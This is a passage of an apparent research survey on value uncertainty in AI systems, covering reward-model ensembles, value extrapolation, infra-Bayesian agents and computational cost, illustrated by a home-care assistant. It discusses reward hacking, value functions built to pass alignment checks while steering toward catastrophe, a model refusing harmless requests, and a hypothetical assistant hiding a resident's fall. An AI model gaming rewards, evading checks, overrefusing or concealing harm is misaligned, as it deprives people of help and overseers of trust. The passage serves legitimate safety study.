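Suppose people also care about a third value, R3, such as being left alone, and protecting it takes some of the same 100 units. If the designer didn't list R3, the mix still puts half the units into people's happiness and half into videos, leaving none for R3. With R3 on the list, each goal would get a third.

Armstrong thinks a system can usually find an acceptable candidate. A system with a good model of the world already represents real people and their moods, so "make actual humans happy" should be easier to find than a goal about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He says he strongly believes this but hasn't proved it.

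A value function can fit human values closely and still be unacceptable. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) call a value function catastrophic if a sufficiently powerful optimiser pursuing it would bring about the worst outcome by human standards. In one of their models, researchers check that the agent's scores rarely differ from human scores by more than a small tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that, however strict this check is, some catastrophic function passes it. They construct one by adding a very thin spike of high value to the human value function at the worst possible state. The spike can be so thin that the check almost never tests a state within it, but a powerful optimiser would still seek out the worst state.

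They also consider agents that care about all the right things but trade them off differently from people. If the possible outcomes are bounded, such an agent can drive human value down to a given level exactly when some option on the Pareto front is that bad. In their example, a restaurant's AI manager cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

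Hiding the fall from the visiting nurse (0 on welfare, 9.1 on autonomy) is an option like this for the home-care assistant. If the true weight on welfare is 0.7, hiding the fall is worth only 2.73, compared with 6.2 for T. An assistant with a single weight below about 0.03 would still choose it, but one that kept every weight from 0.4 to 0.7 would reject it. A set seems to give protection here, provided that it contains the true weight.

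These theorems show that catastrophic functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say the spiked function is not particularly natural and cite evidence that machine learning tends to favour simple functions.

### Members that share their mistakes

Another example from Cross and colleagues shows why disagreement matters. An agent controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains are arriving. In the table, the human scores and the first agent's scores come from Cross and colleagues, and the other two columns are invented for comparison.

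| Outcome | Human value | First agent | Different error | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The first agent alone would crash the trains. If a designer pairs it with the scorer that makes a different error, taking the lower of the two scores for each outcome reproduces the human ranking exactly, even though each scorer alone would choose badly. If the designer pairs it with the scorer that makes the same error, both prefer the crash, and no decision rule can help because the two never disagree.

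Engineers usually build such sets as *ensembles*, groups of reward models that start from different random numbers but often learn from the same data. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier research. In 2024, Coste and colleagues found that combining an ensemble's scores pessimistically reduced *reward hacking*, in which a system earns high scores without giving better answers. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions, but noted that the members of an ensemble can fail in the same ways. They also found that relying on the lowest score could work worse than averaging when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike.

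Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested whether an ensemble of five reward models becomes less certain on unfamiliar material. They gave it ordinary chat, then mathematics, legal questions, and text in Chinese and Japanese. The five models disagreed roughly as much on the unfamiliar material as on the chat. Sun and colleagues' own reward model, by contrast, was clearly more uncertain on the unfamiliar material. It gives each answer a bell curve of possible rewards and measures uncertainty by how much that curve overlaps the curves for other answers.

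A foreign language is easy to recognise as unfamiliar, though. The resident's request for secrecy uses everyday words and only the moral question is new, so a model could pass Sun and colleagues' test and still treat the request as routine.

Armstrong describes a way to find candidates that disagree in relevant ways. Suppose a program learns from images that show the same digit twice, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the program could rely on any of hundreds of curves and strokes. To learn that the two digits can vary separately, the program needs some images where they differ, such as a 0 above a 1, but nobody has to label them. A home-care assistant would similarly need examples of residents asking for secrecy before it could tell that helping people and obeying them are different goals.

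### How good the intervals are

Engineers can also put an interval around each reward. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of doing this, including two kinds of ensemble. The models learned from between 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and the researchers tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. A prediction counted as confident if the two answers' intervals didn't overlap, the same criterion that interval dominance uses.

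The results were fairly good on average. For most methods, the predicted probability that people would prefer an answer was within 0.1 of the actual frequency, and the average error in the interval bounds was below 0.04. No method was best in every setting, and the choice of starting model had more effect than the choice of method. Models already tuned to judge answers usually did better. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence. In one ensemble, the error in the bounds rose sharply at the largest size, 32 billion parameters.

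These figures are weak evidence of how a model will handle rare new cases, because a model can be well calibrated over thousands of comparisons and still be confidently wrong about a kind of case that hardly appears among them. The measure of error in the bounds also penalises only intervals that are too narrow, so a model that always answered "between 0 and 1" would get a perfect score. *RewardUQ* partly corrects for this by ranking models on how often they are confident and right.

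The overlap test also has the same weakness as interval dominance, since it would classify the choice between T and D as uncertain. Comparing the two options within each ensemble member would avoid this.

### Turning disagreement into a choice

Even a good set doesn't help if the decision rule ignores how its members differ. In Armstrong's example, maximality allows the system to spend all 100 units on videos, because no other split is better on both goals. E-admissibility also allows this, because that split is the best for R2. The rules that were most attractive for the home-care assistant would therefore permit the outcome Armstrong wants to prevent. Γ-maximin would choose 50 and 50, like the sum of logarithms, but only if both goals share a scale.

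Designers of reward models usually lower an answer's score when the ensemble disagrees about it. Hahami and colleagues show that three common methods are versions of one formula:

adjusted reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is the reward from each member, and β controls how pessimistic the result is. The formula gives the average reward when β is very large and approaches the lowest reward as β approaches zero. In between, it gives roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the disagreement penalty used in the third method.

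Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 8 and the other two score it at 2. The average is 6.8.

| β | Full formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.48 | 6.48 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 0.40 |

At β = 0.5, the variance penalty gives the answer a score of 0.40, although no model in the ensemble scored it below 2. Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error in a five-member ensemble's estimate at about 71 percent. Their analysis is purely theoretical, so it clarifies what each method assumes but doesn't show which produces better behaviour. All three methods return a single number for each answer, so the system again has a complete ranking of the answers.

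Sun and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour by training a small language model with several kinds of reward. They then had GPT-4o mini compare the trained model's answers with those of GPT-4o.

| Reward used in training | Steps before performance peaked | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Average of five | 896 | 47.0% |
| Lowest of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| Average of five, with variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
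| Sun and colleagues' model, with uncertainty penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the point at which further training made the answers worse, but they barely improved the best result. Sun and colleagues' method delayed that point and also improved the best result. However, their judge was a language model that could make the same mistakes as the reward models, which weakens their evidence here.

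### Scarce data and unsettled values

Most of these methods measure uncertainty from having too little data. *RewardUQ* does so explicitly, assuming that all preferences come from one fixed reward function, with random noise in people's answers. On that assumption, the interval around a reward should shrink with more comparisons.

In the earlier example, 100 annotators preferred K to T by 55 to 45. The estimated difference in reward was 0.20, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.19 to 0.60, which is too wide to establish which option is better. If 10,000 people split in the same proportion, the interval narrows to between 0.16 and 0.24. The reward model then rates K higher with high confidence, although 4,500 people chose T and may be just as sure of their choice as the original 45 were. The additional data reduces uncertainty about the average preference but doesn't reduce the moral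 conflict.

One of Sun and colleagues' tests comes closer to measuring conflict. They reversed the labels on a growing share of the training comparisons, so that the worse answer was marked as better. Their model's uncertainty rose as the share approached half, then fell once the reversed labels became the majority. The ensemble showed no such pattern. This kind of uncertainty may persist with more data because it reflects how mixed the labels are.

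It still doesn't show whether the labels are mixed because of mistakes, hesitation or firm disagreement. The model was also confident when nearly all the labels were reversed, so labels can be consistent and still wrong. To represent the conflict, a designer would have to keep separate valuations for the people who favour K and those who favour T. More data should then make each valuation more precise without moving the two closer together.

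### Planning for the worst world

In Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of *infra-Bayesianism*, an agent keeps a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to all of them, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected value across that set. When the agent updates, it also keeps track of what the plan would have gained in situations that didn't arise. This keeps its later choices consistent with the original plan, which ordinary worst-case rules often fail to do.

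*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working infra-Bayesian agent. In the main experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One gives a point 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The better lever also occasionally takes away 1,000 points in a risky world, but not in a safe one.

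An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent considers both possibilities without assigning them probabilities. Regret is an agent's expected shortfall compared with one that knew from the start whether the world was risky.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
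| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent was far safer than a Bayesian agent that expected 1 percent of worlds to be risky when 99 percent were, but it did no better than a Bayesian agent whose beliefs were right. Because the misinformed agent's error was so extreme, a fairer test of overconfidence would include smaller errors and Bayesian agents with less certain priors.

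The experiment also satisfies the second premise by design. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the trap because Aryal and colleagues had included worlds with traps among its hypotheses. An agent that had never considered such a world would have had no reason to be careful. The agents were also uncertain only about how the levers worked. Nobody disputed that losing 1,000 points was bad, whereas people disagree about how bad it is for the assistant to break a confidence.

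### A test in a video game

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing value extrapolation itself. The agent first learned on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving rewards. The algorithm produced two candidate goals from the images the agent collected while exploring, and these turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

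A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two candidate goals. Another agent showed a person one image for each goal, and the person picked the image with the coin.

| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with one human answer | 71.70% |

Keeping both goals open produced about half the improvement that the agent achieved with a human answer. This is encouraging, but the new agents differed from the standard agent in two ways, because they kept several goals and also learned from the new levels. A standard agent with the same extra experience might have done better too. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result harder for others to check.

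The prudent agent's success may not carry over to moral conflicts. It used a plain average, which was indifferent between all the splits in the happy videos example. An average works in CoinRun because the agent can meet both goals by picking up the coin and then running to the end, but the assistant can't both tell the daughter and keep the secret. The human's task was also unusually easy, since two pictures made the difference obvious and the right answer was not in dispute.

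A direct test on moral cases could follow the same pattern. Researchers would train several systems on cases where welfare and autonomy favour the same option, then test them on cases where they conflict. They would compare a single score, a set of valuations and a four-valued record with the separately recorded judgments of many people.

The single-score system should also be able to defer, starting with the cases in which its top two scores are closest. If all the systems deferred equally often, the best would be the one that made the fewest confident choices that most people reject. The researchers should also include cases involving a value that none of the systems learned, such as the daughter's own right to know, to show what happens when the set is missing a value.

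### What caution costs

A cautious system can lose a great deal in a safe environment. In Aryal and colleagues' safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, which was 99 times that of the Bayesian agent. An agent would lose that much by pulling the worse lever 99 times, so the infra-Bayesian agent seems to have avoided the better lever almost throughout. In another experiment, it kept choosing the lever with the better guaranteed minimum and would have done so however much the other lever could yield. That is wasteful unless an opponent might change the odds.

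Sun and colleagues ran into a similar problem in training. A moderate penalty for uncertainty gave their best results, but the language model failed to learn a stable way of answering when the penalty was five times as large. But penalties don't always make a system more cautious. In their examples, the language model trained with an ordinary reward model had started to refuse harmless requests, while the one trained with the penalty answered them normally.

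Caution also tends to preserve existing practice, because an assistant that changes its behaviour only when every valuation approves will leave that practice in place whenever the valuations disagree. Armstrong's favourite example of successful value extrapolation is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Suppose an adviser in 1800 had kept two readings of that sentence, one that included women and one that didn't. A rule requiring unanimity would have left women without the vote. The adviser would have been less overconfident than someone who held only the narrow reading, but would have given the same advice.

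The fifth premise assumes a safe option, which may not exist either. If the resident has a head injury, waiting for an answer could be the most dangerous choice. Asking a person helps only if that person is available and can judge the case well. Benavoli and colleagues' results on deference show that a robot may have no reason to ask someone it expects to make mistakes.

Finally, one extreme valuation in the assistant's set can control the result. Suppose we add a valuation that scores U at 0, perhaps because it counts any urging as harassment, and otherwise matches the valuation at w = 0.55. Γ-maximin then switches from U to K. Armstrong's sum of logarithms is even more sensitive, because a single score of 0 gives an option a total of −∞. Under maximality, an extreme valuation can stop the assistant from ruling anything out, but it can't force a choice. For example, erasing the record becomes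 permissible if even one valuation ranks it first.

A designer could limit this by ignoring the most extreme scores. But in the example of the ten reward models, the two low scores might come from the only models that detected something wrong with the answer. Ignoring those scores would raise the answer's worst score from 2 to 8, and the remaining scores would show no disagreement.

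## The cost of computing with sets and contradictions

Suppose the daughter calls and asks how the day went. A home-care assistant with a single weight scores five options and picks the highest. An assistant that keeps a range of weights, or a record of contradictions, has more to calculate before it answers. The extra work is trivial with five options, but it can grow very quickly when many facts are uncertain at once.

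Three terms describe this growth. A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and nobody has found such a method. A yes-or-no problem is *coNP-complete* if it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a counterexample proving a "no" answer in polynomial time. These terms describe how the worst case grows, so small instances of an NP-hard problem may still be easy.

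### One choice

The assistant can compare two options by checking only the ends of the weight range, because scores are linear in the weight w. It needs two subtractions to confirm that telling the daughter (T) beats telling her with needless detail (D) at every weight from 0.4 to 0.7.

With several weights or probabilities, the set becomes a *polytope*, a bounded region with flat sides. The same check is then a *linear program*, which finds the highest or lowest value of a linear expression within linear limits. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time. The table gives the number of linear programs each rule needs in the worst case for k options.

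| Rule | Linear programs | 5 options | 256 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | k | 5 | 256 |
| E-admissibility | k | 5 | 256 |
| Interval dominance | 2k − 1 | 9 | 511 |
| Hurwicz | 2k | 10 | 512 |
| Maximality | k(k − 1) | 20 | 65,280 |
| Minimax regret | k(k − 1) | 20 | 65,280 |

Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, halve the maximum number of comparisons for maximality by sorting the options first. The assistant picks any valuation in the set and ranks the options by it. An option can't lose at every valuation to one that ranks below it, so the assistant only has to compare each option with those above it, which takes at most 10 comparisons for five options. If the assistant sorts the home-care options by their scores at w = 0.6, it needs only five, because T eliminates D and erasing the record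 (E) in one comparison each.

Checking the end points of the range is enough to compare two options but not to test E-admissibility, because a slightly better version of urging the resident to tell her (U) would be best only in the middle of the range. The assistant therefore has to search the whole range for a weight at which U is best, which takes one linear program.

Nakharutai and colleagues timed several methods for maximality on random problems with up to 256 options and 64 possible outcomes. The sorting method was the fastest throughout. Another method was about ten times slower because its programs are so large, even though it solves only one per option. The number of programs a method solves can therefore be a poor guide to its running time.

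They also found that filtering with interval dominance beforehand slowed the fastest methods, which weakens the case for using it as a quick first step. With 256 options, the filter can require 511 programs, whereas the sorting method requires only 255 if a single option survives.

All these counts rely on the score being linear in whatever is uncertain. If facts and values are both uncertain, the score multiplies probabilities by weights and is no longer linear. When the moral range has only two ends, the assistant can solve the program for the probabilities once with w fixed at 0.4 and once with w fixed at 0.7, which doubles the work. With many moral values, the number of corners to try can become very large.

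### Many uncertain facts

A *Bayesian network* is a graph of variables in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on the variables with arrows pointing to it. A *credal network* gives each variable a set of distributions instead of one. Suppose the probability of a head injury is between 0.1 and 0.3, and a headache has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 after an injury and 0.1 to 0.3 otherwise. The lowest probability of a headache is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16, and the highest is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48.

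These three intervals have eight combinations of endpoints. Twenty independent intervals have 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. A computer that tries a million combinations a second would need about a second for 20 intervals, 13 days for 40, and more than 36,000 years for 60.

Finding the worst case in a network is hard partly because the probabilities multiply, so the worst end of one probability's range can depend on the others. Suppose two independent sensors each report a fall with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. They are least likely to agree when one probability is 0.4 and the other is 0.6, so the worst value for the first depends on the second. A score that adds up 20 independently weighted values has just as many combinations, but the assistant can find the minimum by setting each weight separately to whichever end lowers the score.

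*On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) shows how the difficulty of updating on evidence depends on the shape of the graph and the definition of independence. Under *strong independence*, variables are independent in every extreme distribution in the set. Under *epistemic irrelevance*, learning the value of one variable leaves the set of probabilities for the other unchanged.

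| Shape of the network | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of hidden states with observations, predicting the last state | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree (each variable has at most one parent) | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| At most one path between any two variables | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Several paths between variables | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

The class NP^PP is probably much harder than NP, because even checking one candidate solution can require adding up an enormous number of probabilities.

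Epistemic irrelevance is easier to compute with than strong independence, but it can give a wider probability interval. In an example from Mauá and colleagues, two variables each equal 0 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. The lowest probability that they match is 0.5 under strong independence and 5/11, or about 0.45, under epistemic irrelevance. A designer who thinks there is one true distribution that nobody knows exactly should still use strong independence.

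Under strong independence, updating takes polynomial time if every variable has two values and there is at most one path between any two variables. If variables can have three values, updating is NP-hard even in a tree. Recording a head injury as "none", "mild" or "severe" instead of "yes" or "no" can therefore remove the guarantee of polynomial-time updating.

Designers can also limit where they put the intervals. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) describes networks of two-valued variables in which every part with several paths uses exact probabilities, and the parts connect without forming loops. Updating such a network is essentially no harder than updating an ordinary Bayesian network of the same shape. This pattern seems sensible for the assistant, which could use intervals for the few probabilities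 that matter and exact figures elsewhere.

### Planning over several evenings

Designers often model choices over time as a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions, the reward for each action, and the probability of each transition between states. The standard method works backwards, adding each action's immediate reward to the expected value of the states that may follow. In a robust version, designers plan for the worst model in a set.

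Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that planning for the worst case remains efficient when the set is *rectangular*, meaning that the uncertainty separates by state, or by state and action. The worst case in one state then does not restrict the worst case in another, so the planner can handle each state separately.

*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) reports that without that separation, even finding the worst-case value of a fixed plan is NP-hard when linear constraints link the uncertain transitions. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the proof uses a process with only one available action. The difficulty therefore comes from finding the worst transitions, not from choosing between actions.

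Moral weights also violate the separation condition, since a weight of 0.4 on Monday should still be 0.4 on Tuesday. But this doesn't make planning with them NP-hard, because the weights affect only the rewards, not the transitions. If the transitions are known, a plan's expected score is w times its total welfare plus (1 − w) times its total autonomy. This score is linear in w, so the worst case is again at one of the two end points. A single linear program can find the plan with the best worst-case score by choosing how often, on average, to take each action in each state.

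But the backwards method gives the wrong answer here. Suppose the resident falls on two evenings and asks for secrecy both times, and the total score is the sum of the two evenings' scores. The method uses a separate worst-case weight for each evening.

| Plan | Lowest total, one shared weight | Lowest total, separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the confidence (K) once and tell (T) once | 11 | 9.2 |
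| Urge the resident (U) twice | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Keep the confidence twice | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Tell twice | 8.8 | 8.8 |

With separate weights, the assistant chooses U twice. With a shared weight w, K and T together score (9 − 6w) + (2 + 6w) = 11 whatever the weight is, which beats choosing U twice. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in general, the backwards method finds the worst-case value for the smallest separable set that contains the real one. In a large problem, that separable set can be much bigger than the real one.

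They also prove that if the set of rewards is convex, closed and bounded, some best plan depends only on the current state, so the assistant doesn't have to remember earlier evenings. In this example, such a plan has the assistant toss a fair coin between K and T each evening. The earlier moral objections to lotteries apply to this plan, and Grand-Clément adds that random choices are hard to explain to healthcare practitioners.

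The assistant can use a linear program to test whether a plan is permitted, but it shouldn't try to show people every permitted plan. Over ten such evenings, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, ways to choose one option each evening. E-admissibility permits 1,024 of them, because any mixture of K and T ties for first when w is exactly 7/12.

Planning becomes hard again when an unknown fact affects the transitions on every evening, as the daughter's temperament may affect how she responds to each call. A designer can pretend that her temperament varies independently from state to state, which makes the calculation manageable but the assistant too cautious.

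### Reasoning with contradictions

Tolerating contradictions adds surprisingly little to the cost of logic. The table compares three logics for statements built from "and", "or" and "not".

| Question | Classical logic | Logic of Paradox (LP) | Belnap–Dunn logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can these statements all hold together? | NP-complete | Always yes | Always yes |
| Does this statement hold without premises? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Always no |
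| Does this conclusion follow from these premises? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

"NP-complete" means NP-hard, but with solutions that a computer can check quickly.

Checking entailment in Belnap–Dunn logic is no harder than in classical logic because a program can translate the Belnap–Dunn problem into a classical one. It replaces each simple statement A with two classical statements, "something supports A" and "something counts against A", and treats them as independent. This doubles the number of simple statements but barely changes the size of the problem. For LP, the program also requires that at least one of the two statements holds for each A.

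Entailment is also no easier in the two paraconsistent logics than in classical logic. In either one, a formula F entails "A and not A, or B and not B", continued through all the simple statements in F, exactly when F cannot be true classically. A fast method for deciding entailment in either logic would therefore also quickly decide whether any classical formula can be true.

It is easy to check whether a conclusion follows in Belnap–Dunn logic when the premises are a list of alternatives, each joining simple statements or their negations with "and", and the conclusion joins such items with "or". A program only has to check that every alternative shares an item with the conclusion. But putting premises into this form can take a lot of computation, since 20 separate premises of the form "A or B" expand into 1,048,576 alternatives.

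Simple if-then rules over a list of facts are easier to use in practice. When the set of rules is fixed, drawing every conclusion takes time polynomial in the number of people, drugs or other things the facts mention.

A four-valued record can also be much shorter than a list of consistent alternatives. Suppose a care policy has ten unrelated conflicts like the one about telling the daughter. A program that resolves each conflict one way or the other has 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of conclusions. The four-valued record has ten entries marked "both". It is shorter because it leaves open what to do about each conflict.

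### Asking a language model

If a language model supplies the judgments, running the model usually takes far more time than evaluating the logic. In the verify-and-refute method, Allen and colleagues repeat each of the two questions n times and take a majority vote, which requires 2n model calls per simple statement, or six when n = 3.

Allen and colleagues' medication program had 712 conclusions, which required 4,272 calls to the model. These calls took 463 seconds, while the logical part of the same step took 0.006 seconds. Checking the finished record took another 297 seconds, including further calls to the model. The calls for different statements are independent, so they can run in parallel, and Allen and colleagues estimate that running 50 at a time would cut the 463 seconds to under 10.

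At the same speed, the home-care assistant would need 30 calls and a little over three seconds to judge whether each of its five options is permissible. Longer reasoning would make this much slower. In the tests on factual questions, a pair of verify-and-refute judgments took 30 to 37 seconds on average, depending on the test and the size of the models. That was roughly 2.6 to 3 times as long as asking one true-or-false question, and used about twice as much text. Newer models may be faster, but the method will still need at least two answers per statement.

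### Approximating from inside and outside

When exact calculation is too slow, a designer can keep only some members of the set. This *inner approximation* can miss the lowest and highest scores, so it tends to understate disagreement. Suppose a designer draws five weights at random from the range 0.4 to 0.7. About 9 percent of the time, all five will fall on the same side of 7/12, and the assistant will report that T and K have a settled order. With a range of 0.4 to 0.6, this happens about 65 percent of the time.

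Deliberately choosing the members avoids this. In the home-care case, two models at 0.4 and 0.7 detect every disagreement between pairs of options. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) likewise uses only the extreme points of a credal set, but its neural networks only approximate the updated distributions, so the final intervals are not exact.

The infra-Bayesian agent of Aryal and colleagues also stores only extreme points. Updating adds no new points, so learning takes little computation. But averaging several sets can multiply the number of points, since each combination of one point from every set may become a new extreme point. Averaging ten hypotheses with two points each can produce 1,024 points. Their implementation handles only problems in which the state doesn't change, so it gives little evidence of how much computation long plans would need.

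An *outer approximation* instead includes more than the real set. The simplest one stores a separate interval for each option's score, which makes the settled choice between T and D look open.

Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, test a more refined version for chains of variables. In the headache example, their method assigns 0.1 of the probability to an injury, 0.7 to no injury, and the remaining 0.2 to "either". To find the lowest probability of a headache, the exact calculation gives the "either" part the lower of the two headache probabilities, 0.1, while their method multiplies the two and uses 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The range for the probability of a headache widens from 0.16–0.48 to 0.154–0.486.

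The error is small here but grows along a chain. If a second link has the same numbers, the excess width more than doubles. Sangalli and colleagues conclude that the intervals are often too wide to be useful. They also show that some quick methods of this kind can make the interval too narrow at one end. In one example, a different way of assigning the probabilities gives a lower bound of 0.54 when the true one is 0.52.

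Which error matters more depends on what the assistant does when it finds disagreement. If it defers to a person, an inner approximation can make it act when it should ask, while an outer one can make it ask too often. A designer could use both, treating the choice between T and D as settled if T beats D throughout the outer approximation, and the choice between T and K as open if a few members of the real set disagree about it. The assistant then needs a slower, exact calculation only for the pairs that neither test decides.

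### Matching the method to the time available

Most of these difficulties also affect systems that use single scores. Updating an ordinary Bayesian network is computationally hard in general, and so is classical entailment. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) treats the computational difficulty of morality as a separate challenge from its many parts and people's disagreements about it. The thesis includes a 2024 paper on the computational complexity of ethics and examines how computing resources both enable and constrain ethical decisions. A fair comparison with single scores should therefore count only the computation that sets or contradictions add.

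Stenseke also argues for building moral machines from the bottom up, paying close attention to the practices they will work in. This reduces computation, because a home-care assistant can start with a short list of options and leave out most of the considerations that might matter to a general adviser. The following limits are rough and assume that solving a small linear program takes about a millisecond and checking one combination of end points takes a microsecond.

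| Time available | What is practical |
|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Comparing a few hundred options at two end points; looking up a stored four-valued record |
| A few seconds | Any of the rules for about 50 options with several uncertain weights; verify-and-refute judgments on a handful of statements with short answers |
| Several minutes | Maximality for 256 options; a record of several hundred statements; a network with fewer than 30 uncertain intervals, by trying every combination |
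| Advance preparation only | Larger networks that need exact answers; long plans in which the same unknown fact affects many transitions |

Using a range of moral weights adds almost nothing to the assistant's response time on the daughter's call. Judging new statements with a language model could cause a noticeable delay, so the assistant should check the agency's policy for contradictions before any calls come in. The hardest calculations concern what will happen after a call, and some of them remain even if the designer goes back to a single moral weight.
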